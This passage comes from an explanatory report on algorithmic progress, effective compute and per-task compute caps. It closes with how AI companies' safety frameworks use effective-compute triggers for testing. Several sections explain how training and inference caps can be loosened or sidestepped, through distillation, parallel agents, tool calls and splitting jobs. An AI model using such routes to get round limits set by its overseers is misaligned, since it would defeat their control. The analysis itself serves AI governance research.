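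Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. A DeepSeek model scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Overall, Scher expects catch-up of 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Seven and a half months after releasing Qwen2.5-72B, the Chinese company Alibaba released a much smaller Qwen3 model that did better on the benchmarks with about a tenth as much training compute. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. However, the smaller model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer.

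Distillation alone can produce savings of this size. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. This thirtyfold saving doesn't make a budget of 10^25 FLOP equivalent to one of 3 × 10^26. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, there is no better teacher to copy, so distillation only reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities. Ho points out that the usual definition of effective compute fails in this case. A regulator can use a catch-up rate to estimate how soon small developers will match today's leading models, but not what the leading developer will achieve next year on a fixed budget.

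### What the gains consist of

Ho's best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, grows 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He finds this hard to reconcile with what he knows of the models. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million, but their designs are not that different.

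He thinks better training data explains much of the gap. Early developers scraped text from the web and barely processed it. Developers now filter it, rewrite it, use other models to generate more of it, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. They could keep doing so under a cap on training compute, because the cap doesn't limit how much work goes into a token before a model is trained on it.

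Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to sort the gains into five types. He estimates that the first, changes to the core learning algorithm such as the network's design and the optimizer, has raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The second is techniques for handling long texts, which he doesn't know how to measure. The third is fitting a program to particular chips, which can speed up a careless first version many times over but is limited because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip. The fourth is data. The fifth is changes that add new abilities, such as reasoning training, which he doesn't think anyone can sensibly express as a saving in compute. One commenter disagreed about reasoning training, because a small model with it can match a larger model without it.

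Figures that another commenter collected support Byrnes's claim about the ceiling. Large training runs achieved about 30 percent of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and about 40 percent in 2024. Engineers did a great deal of work in those years, mostly to keep ever larger clusters of faster chips equally busy.

Byrnes tested his account on Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which cost 600 times less than the original. He suggests that cheaper hardware reduced the cost 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, fitting the program to the chips 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. The hardware figure looks too low. Chip prices and speeds account for about 21-fold, which leaves the same 28-fold as before for the other three factors, instead of his 100-fold. He still seems right about the data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy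 used a collection of educational pages and then tested the model's knowledge and reasoning.

Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model. His low figure for the core algorithm is based mostly on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, investigated where the gains in the 2024 estimate came from. If the compute needed for training halved every 8 months, language models would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group ran ablation experiments on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one part at a time and measuring how much worse the model got. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

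Most of the parts made little difference to training efficiency. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. The modern optimizer gave a factor of 1.67, and the modern way of encoding word order gave 1.44 over the original. A newer activation function, the formula a network applies to its internal signals, gave 1.17. The schedule for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5 percent.

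The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but when the group reversed all four at once, they found only a 1.33-fold gain. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Combining the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

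Together, the tested changes, including the Transformer, improved training efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and the remaining known improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

They found most of the missing factor by changing the scale. Before 2017, the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The group trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted the part of the loss that training can remove:

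LSTM: *L* − *L*₀ = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer: *L* − *L*₀ = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows in proportion to *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in *C* multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

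The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase on a larger model. For a compute budget 100 times as large, their formula gives a model 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that size and text should grow about equally, so roughly tenfold each. The mistake wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan had tested, but much more as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it reduced the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7.

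For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's balance contributes a factor of 352, the new balance 3.7, and everything else they counted 2.6. Because the factors multiply, they compare logarithms, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total. The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for a steady halving every 8 months. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold.

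These figures are extrapolated from experiments that took three days on eight older chips. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute, and Ho called it heroic when he reviewed an earlier version. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still pass through the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Tuning LSTMs as carefully as people have tuned Transformers might also narrow the gap. The claim that most of the gain came from the two scale-dependent changes is more reliable, since it held under each of these adjustments.

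But scale dependence can't be the whole explanation. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his review even though training compute grew little. Better data would explain this more easily than improvements that need scale. The group didn't test changes in data, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning training.

### Low caps and high caps

If efficiency gains grow with scale, a low cap on training compute should loosen more slowly than a high one. Over the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues cover, efficiency at 10^16 FLOP rose 20-fold, or by a factor of 1.3 a year, so effective compute doubled about every two and a half years. At the 2023 budget, it doubled about every 11 months.

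*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, makes a similar comparison. Along the historical path, on which each year's models used that year's larger budgets, efficiency grew 21,400-fold and doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it grew 155-fold and doubled about every 13 months. These totals come from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who later revised the historical gain down to 3,360-fold. Forethought also spread the gains over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, whereas Ho converted nearly the same historical total to 2.23-fold growth a year, a doubling about every 10 months. The doubling times are therefore doubtful, but their ratio does not depend on the period chosen. On those totals, progress at 10^18 FLOP was about half as fast as along the historical path.

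Even the slower rate probably overstates how fast efficiency will grow under a low cap from now on, because almost all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from switching to Transformers, which a developer setting a cap today would already have. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than people have assumed from the figure of 3 times a year.

However, speedrun contestants cut the operations needed to train a small model almost 14-fold in under a year, at a scale where Gundlach and colleagues found only a 1.33-fold gain from four well-known changes. Part of the difference is that Karpathy's starting program trained on 10 billion tokens, about four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of that size, so it had obvious waste to remove. The contestants also used methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as Muon. A low cap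 may therefore be stable only if the developer starts from an efficient program.

Some improvements may also favour small budgets. Forethought cites research which found that filtering training text helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until keeping all the text works better. Other techniques seem to need scale. Reasoning training rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, so a model too weak to solve any of them learns nothing. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which a network has many specialized blocks but uses only a few for each token, may also need scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold saving, but two papers that Forethought cites put the saving at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with compute.

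Distilling from a larger teacher model removes much of the advantage of a low compute cap. Byrnes expects a 50-billion-parameter model distilled from Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's largest models, to be better than a model of the same size distilled from its predecessor Opus 3.5. If a developer repeats the distillation whenever a better teacher appears, the small model improves along with the frontier, while each of its own training runs stays under the cap.

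AI services are well suited to this method. A company with one large general model could use it to teach hundreds of small ones to translate, schedule or write code. A cap on the compute used to train each service would then be a poor guide to how capable the services are. The company could also count the teacher's compute, but it would have to decide how much to count toward each student. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and has 1,000 students, counting the full amount toward each student would put them all over any low cap. Dividing it equally would add 10^23 FLOP to each student's total, and that share would shrink as the company added more students, even though each student would have learned just as much.

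### Why effective compute is not one number

The steady multiplier in *E* = *R* × *m*^*t* is a reasonable approximation only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. When it does not, the saving is a function of compute, and effective compute becomes

*E* = *C* × *f*(*C*)

The function *f* also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each trains with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold saving when measured against ordinary Transformers. The 63 percent growth involves no new discoveries. It comes entirely from larger compute budgets, which increase the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, and it would stop under a fixed cap.

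Byrnes thinks that the 8-month halving time is largely an artefact of this kind, because the 2024 fit treats benefits from scaling up the Transformer as progress over time. A commenter replied that the data contain models of many sizes from every year after 2018, so a statistical fit could in principle separate the effect of time from that of scale. The commenter admitted that the data are too noisy to do this well.

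The choice of reference could decide whether a model breaks a rule, even if everyone calculates its effective compute correctly. For example, a rule might forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, and a mixture-of-experts model might be trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of raw compute. If the reference is an LSTM, the model's effective compute is 3,360 times its raw compute, or about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than four times the limit. If the reference is an ordinary modern Transformer, its effective compute is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, several hundred times below the limit.

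Effective compute also varies with the task. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more training compute on difficult science and mathematics questions. The same training would barely improve a model's loss on Wikipedia text, so one model can have several values of effective compute even with the reference algorithm fixed. An operator who caps a translation service would need to measure progress in translation, because an index of mostly mathematics, coding and science questions could rise much faster or slower than translation improves.

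## What a fixed budget per task buys from a deployed model

A company that limits the compute for training a translation service still has to decide how much the service may use to translate each text. A limit on this inference compute is closer to Drexler's proposal, which bounds the resources for each task.

For a language model, what such a cap buys depends on three quantities: the operations per token (*f*), the tokens per attempt (*n*) and the chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*). If the service can recognize a correct answer and tries again after each failure, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The compute it uses per solved task is therefore

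*K* = *f* × *n* / *p*

Suppose a planning service uses 140 billion FLOP per token and writes 10,000 tokens per plan, and one plan in five works. Each attempt takes 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so a working plan takes five times that on average. The next release uses a fifth as many FLOP per token and half as many tokens per plan, and four plans in five work. Although none of these three changes is dramatic by itself, together they cut the compute per working plan by a factor of 5 × 2 × 4, or 40.

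If the operator capped each request at 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, the old model could make one attempt and the new model could make ten. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of producing a working plan, ten attempts would raise the chance of at least one working plan to about 89 percent. The actual gain would be smaller because real attempts are not independent, and a model that fails a hard task often fails it again for the same reason.

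The service also needs a way to identify good attempts. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, observe that for many early uses of language models, checking an answer was about as hard as producing one, so extra attempts helped little. Code is different because a program can test it. When the check is imperfect, more attempts also raise the chance that a perverse plan will pass.

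### Fewer operations per token

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, plus some for looking back at earlier text. For *N* parameters, *l* layers of width *w*, and *c* tokens of earlier text, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give

*f* = 2*N* + 2 × *l* × *w* × *c*

For a model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, the first term, for computation with the parameters, is 140 billion FLOP per token. The second, for attention to earlier text, is about 1.3 billion after 1,000 tokens and 131 billion after 100,000, so each token late in a long session takes nearly twice as many operations as one at the start. A cap on tokens therefore doesn't fix the number of operations, even if the model doesn't change.

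Developers can reduce the first term by distilling a large model into a small one or by making the model sparse. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It needs about 74 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need about 1.3 trillion.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked for the models that gave the best results for the money on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, sparse mixture-of-experts models made up much of the best-value group at moderate and high prices. Dense models were better value at the lowest prices but seemed to stop improving at an error rate of around 40 percent. The comparison can't show that sparsity caused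 the difference, because the sparse models were often newer and had other improvements.

Low-precision arithmetic helps in a different way, by saving memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35, so it fits on one H100 instead of two. Like the speedrun's switch to 16-bit numbers, this lets a developer do more under a cap on chips, but not under a cap on FLOP.

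### Fewer tokens, and more successes

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and it can be far longer than the answer. Developers can shorten it by rewarding correct answers that use fewer tokens. Models of similar ability differ widely in the total cost of an answer. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index but cost about a third as much, at $1.04 per task. Because these costs are in dollars, the gap may reflect profit margins and model sizes as well as the length of the answers.

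Newer models do not always use less compute. Claude Fable 5 cost $3.14 per task on the same company's index, while Fable 5.1 cost $3.69, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) attributes the increase to more expensive answers and reasoning. If a model has learned to think for longer, a tight cap could cut it off before it answers, so an upgrade might make a capped service worse until someone trains the model to be brief.

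An operator who caps tokens also has to decide which ones to count. A coding agent rereads the whole session at each turn, though the provider stores (caches) most of the earlier calculations so it does not have to repeat them. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that, for a coding agent set to low thinking effort, cached text made up 90 percent of the tokens and 27 percent of the cost at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agent's own output made up under 4 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the cost. A cap that counted every token equally would mostly limit rereading, so an engineer could trim the session history to let the agent write many times more under the same cap.

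The success rate depends mainly on training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, can raise *p* without changing the size of the model. When it raises *p* from zero, the compute saved has no finite value, because the old model would never have finished. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that such training has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's test tasks, that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. It also says that much of this gain comes from teaching models to use longer outputs well, so a strict cap on tokens would prevent some of it.

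### Finishing sooner without saving operations

Some improvements let a model do more within a time limit even though they use more operations. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. Speculative decoding uses this idle time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as text the large model writes alone.

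Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8. If it accepts all four, it adds one more of its own. The average yield of a pass is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. If the large model processes five positions to produce a little over three tokens on average, it performs about 1.5 times as many operations per token as it would without drafts, and the small model's operations add to that. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, reported generating text two to three times as fast. An operator with a 30-second limit would therefore get two to three times as much text, while an operator with a FLOP limit would get less than without drafts.

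Parallel work weakens a time cap much more. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential inference, in which a model extends one line of reasoning, from parallel inference, in which it makes many attempts and then votes or picks the best. If one attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent parallel attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success in the same time, using ten times the operations. An hour is much less restrictive for a hundred cooperating agents than for one, which weakens Shah's hope that a service would have no time to acquire resources and profit from them.

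A cap on hardware speed has a similar weakness, because a chip's rated speed doesn't measure its memory or its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

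### What happened to the price of a task

Companies rarely publish how many operations their models use, so most evidence about deployed models is in dollars. One of the largest recorded price falls is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. In 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. The price had fallen nearly 6,000-fold in under two years.

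That comparison probably exaggerates the general trend. OpenAI was trying to set a record and had little reason to economize. The $3,000 is an estimate, because o3 had no public price at the time. Developers have also had example puzzles to train on since 2019.

Several researchers have measured the trend across more models. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published an estimate that follows the cheapest model able to reach a given score at each date. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five tests of mathematics, science and game-playing skill and accounted for both the number of tokens each model used and the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues also priced whole test runs, mostly for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly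 every two months*, tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on two coding tests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to build a price index for the whole market, adjusted for each model's capability.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | Fixed score on coding tests | About two years | 64-fold |
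| Epoch AI | Fixed score, cheapest model | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token of fixed quality, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Emberson and Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, while Zhu's covers posted prices across the market, including models that are poor value. An operator who wants to know how much a malicious or careless user could get for a dollar should look at the cheapest model. Someone budgeting for an office that rarely changes supplier may find Zhu's figure more useful.

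Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other estimates are higher partly because they start earlier, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Some of those estimates also ignore the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use, and a lower price per token saves nothing if token use rises in proportion.

Within each estimate, recent capabilities get cheaper fastest. Pplware reports that prices fall by an average of 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would compound to about 75-fold and 5-fold. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. A cap in dollars would therefore loosen fastest for the newest capabilities, which safety staff have had the least time to study.

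Emberson and Roodman's most striking example also comes from GPQA Diamond, where they estimate that o3 answered 81 percent of the questions correctly at about $0.30 each. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. They warn that companies may have trained models specifically for such tests and that a good score is not the same as useful work. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that headlines about prices falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands within five years rely on extrapolation, because the measurements only begin in 2023.

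Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. On a logarithmic scale, one version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79, and a third fell by 0.48, each over a different set of months, and all three 95 percent intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model used the same number in earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest at some level in Epoch AI's study, so they can't be used to test that study's 13-fold figure. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result for completed tasks, but the November version withdraws it.

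Even the decline in price per token is uncertain. The 1.7-fold figure corresponds to a fall of about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

### From dollars back to operations

Prices fall for several reasons, and only some of them affect a cap in FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They looked only at open-weight models, because any company can host one, so competition should push its price towards the cost of the chips. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, including distillation, sparse models and improved training data.

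On these figures, a cap in dollars would become 125 to 1,000 times looser in three years, and a cap in FLOP about 27 times looser. The FLOP figure may still be somewhat too high, because dividing out hardware prices doesn't remove the gains from low-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier, neither of which reduces the number of operations. The figure would also include any price cuts hosts made by accepting lower profits to win customers.

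A company can also change its prices without changing its models. In 2026 OpenAI cut the list prices of its existing GPT-5.6 models by 20 to 80 percent, according to the newsletter Latent Space. An 80 percent cut lets a customer with a fixed dollar budget buy five times as many tokens, but each token still takes the same number of operations. After the cut, Luna matched the score of GPT-5.4, the flagship of four months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's index at about one-thirteenth of the price per token.

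Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that whoever reaches a new level first may be able to charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, some of the steepest price drops reflect the end of a temporary monopoly. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also concludes that production costs need not be falling as fast as prices.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the increase reflects longer tasks. It estimates that a frontier model costs about 3 percent as much as a person on tasks so long that the model completes only half of them, and that this cost ratio has not risen as models improved. Either way, a fixed budget per task keeps some frontier work out of reach,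 at least until its price falls.

### Progress with the budget held still

Anyone setting a cap in dollars would want to know how fast scores rise at a constant price. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this with two regressions. The first related test scores to the date alone. The second added the price of running the test, so its date coefficient measures progress at a fixed price. On GPQA Diamond, that coefficient was about half as large as in the first regression, so a buyer with a fixed budget per question would have seen roughly half the progress reported in headlines.

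The budget mattered much less on competition mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. Gundlach and colleagues think reinforcement learning may explain this, because it improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run. The software result comes from only 19 models. If that result is right, a per-task budget was least effective in coding and mathematics, where companies had trained their models hardest.

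Measuring progress on fixed hardware, rather than at a fixed price, removes the effect of profit margins and cheaper chips. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If a rule had limited a service to one such card to keep it well behind the frontier, the service would still have matched the leading systems of a year earlier, provided its owner kept installing new models.

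ARC Prize's Kaggle contests are stricter, because an entry has to solve hidden puzzles on a machine that the organizers supply. In 2024 entries had 12 hours and no internet access, so they could not call a larger model elsewhere. *ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) records that the best score on the hidden puzzles rose that year from 33 to 55.5 percent. Several leading entries used test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before answering. An operator who thinks of training and inference as separate activities might not have capped the compute this uses. The AI Mathematical Olympiad, another Kaggle contest, is less informative here because its second round had both harder problems and faster machines.

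### Paying in training instead

A developer can often use more compute in training so that each task takes less. The simplest way is to train a small model on far more text than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the ratio from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, about 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with roughly 77 billion parameters. The larger model would have been more capable, but each token would have taken nearly ten times as many operations.

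Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give figures for how much training compute a developer can save by using more inference compute. Raising inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding the savings continue, reaching three to four orders of magnitude when inference compute rises by five to six. On one mathematics test they cite, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times the training compute.

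*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a similar rule of thumb: each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27. Ord adds that many methods of using more inference stop helping well before 10,000 times, though companies have been raising that limit. The gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer and on tasks that take people a long time.

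The same rates give a rough idea of how much less a per-task cap restricts a model when its training budget grows. In a model trained with the optimal balance of size and text, the operations per token rise with the square root of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put them at about 10^11 for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a developer makes up for a training run of that size by using 1,000 times that amount at inference, or 10^14 FLOP. If this replaces two orders of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do as well with its normal amount, about 10^12. Using 100 times as much compute for training would then cut the compute for each answer 100-fold. At the other end of their range, where 100 times the inference compute saves the same amount of training compute, the cut would be only tenfold.

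These rates are difficult to apply to real requests. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the baseline of 10^11 FLOP as compute per request, but it is about what such a model uses to write one token. An ordinary answer of a few thousand tokens uses more than a thousand times as much. In their worked example, they also count the step from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude when it is four. They call the example purely illustrative and point out that the experiments behind current estimates of such savings were not designed to measure them. The AI laws they review limit training compute but not inference compute.

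Ord describes a way to repeat the trade through cycles of search and training, which is how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go and Leela learned chess. A company can do something similar with a language model by generating many proofs or programs, keeping those that pass a check, and training the next model on them. The new model may then do in one attempt what took the old one a hundred. If the operator had capped the service at one attempt because the old model needed a hundred, the new model would succeed within the cap, with the same size and running cost.

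### The same weights with better surroundings

Freezing the weights would stop all of these gains from training, but changes to the prompts, the tools or the code around the model could still bring gains. The definition of a frozen service therefore includes all three.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made the first broad estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed improvements that developers had made after a model's main training, such as better prompts, web browsers, and programs that generate many answers and choose one. For each, they estimated how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. Some of these methods change the weights, since a model may need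 fine-tuning to use a browser well, but fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

Those figures are for models from 2023. One of the best-known prompts then was an instruction to think step by step, which reasoning models now do by default. Training therefore already provides some of the gains that used to come from prompting, and a new prompt may add less than it once did.

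The way a job is described can still matter a great deal on a particular task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* tested a coding agent on five software repairs, with eleven ways of describing each job and several levels of thinking effort. On one repair, the agent succeeded 47 percent of the time at low effort when given only the original bug report. At higher effort it succeeded 99 percent of the time, and with the ten more structured descriptions it averaged 99.6 percent. A clearer description therefore helped about as much as more thinking, without any change to the weights. Either one roughly doubled the success rate *p*, which roughly halves the number of attempts per solved task. On most of the other repairs the agent almost always succeeded anyway, so the study doesn't show how common such large effects are.

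A cap on a model's tokens does not limit the computation done by the tools it calls. A scheduling service might use 200,000 tokens to reason about truck routes, or use 2,000 to formulate the problem for a MILP solver that finds a better schedule in seconds. The service also improves whenever the solver does, even if the model stays the same. An operator could count the solver's operations too, but that is harder when another company runs the tool and keeps its compute secret.

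The surrounding code can also split one job into many requests. A coordinating program might use one copy of a model to outline a plan, 20 copies to work on the parts, and another to criticize the result. Each request could stay within its cap while the whole job used more than 20 times that amount. To limit the whole job, the operator has to set a single budget for it and count every call against that budget, including calls that one service makes to another. In Drexler's model, where services routinely use other services, a simple request could set off a long chain of calls, and someone would have to decide which ones count as part of the job.

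## Safety rules written in compute, and attempts to keep them meaningful

Several companies and governments have written safety rules in terms of compute while expecting algorithms to improve. Most of these rules set a threshold at which a developer must take a step such as testing a model or reporting it to a regulator, rather than capping compute. Better algorithms weaken these rules much as they weaken a cap, because a developer can reach the capability that a rule was meant to catch while staying below the threshold.

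### Deciding when to test a model again

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was a voluntary commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as more training compute. Under the second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic used effective compute to decide when a model needed thorough testing.

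Under that policy, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Thorough tests for such abilities could take about a month, so the company wanted a quicker way to tell when to run them. It chose a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last thoroughly tested model as the trigger.

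Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase as the improvement in performance it would get by training the baseline model with *K* times as much compute. It planned to measure this during pre-training, on a weighted mix of datasets related to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science. For example, if the baseline's loss follows the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, quadrupling the compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 12 percent. Any new model that achieved this reduction would be due for testing, whether the gain came from four times the operations or from a better optimizer.

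Measuring from the last tested model also makes the choice of reference algorithm matter less than it would for a permanent limit, because two successive models from one company usually have similar designs. Anthropic still called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

The fourfold trigger covered only the pre-trained model. Anthropic had no metric for later improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and the software around the model, so it required thorough testing after six months' worth of them had accumulated. The first version of the policy had set this interval at three months, but Anthropic lengthened it because teams had been testing so often that the quality of the tests suffered.

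The policy includes Anthropic's rough estimates that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, and that post-training improvements had added another factor of 3. Compute and efficiency together grew nearly 12-fold a year, so the trigger would have required tests about every seven months. If Anthropic had stopped increasing its training compute, efficiency gains alone would still have required tests about every 16 months, while a trigger in raw FLOP would never have required them again.

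OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted frameworks that Anthropic considers broadly similar to its own. Commentators usually say that OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework triggers tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, and DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework at every sixfold increase. At the growth rates Anthropic estimated, OpenAI would have had to test about every three months and DeepMind about every nine.

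Another rule in Anthropic's 2024 policy was closer to a cap. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as at least the same effective compute. Unlike a limit in raw FLOP, this rule covered gains from better methods, at least if the pre-training measurements captured them.

### What became of the triggers

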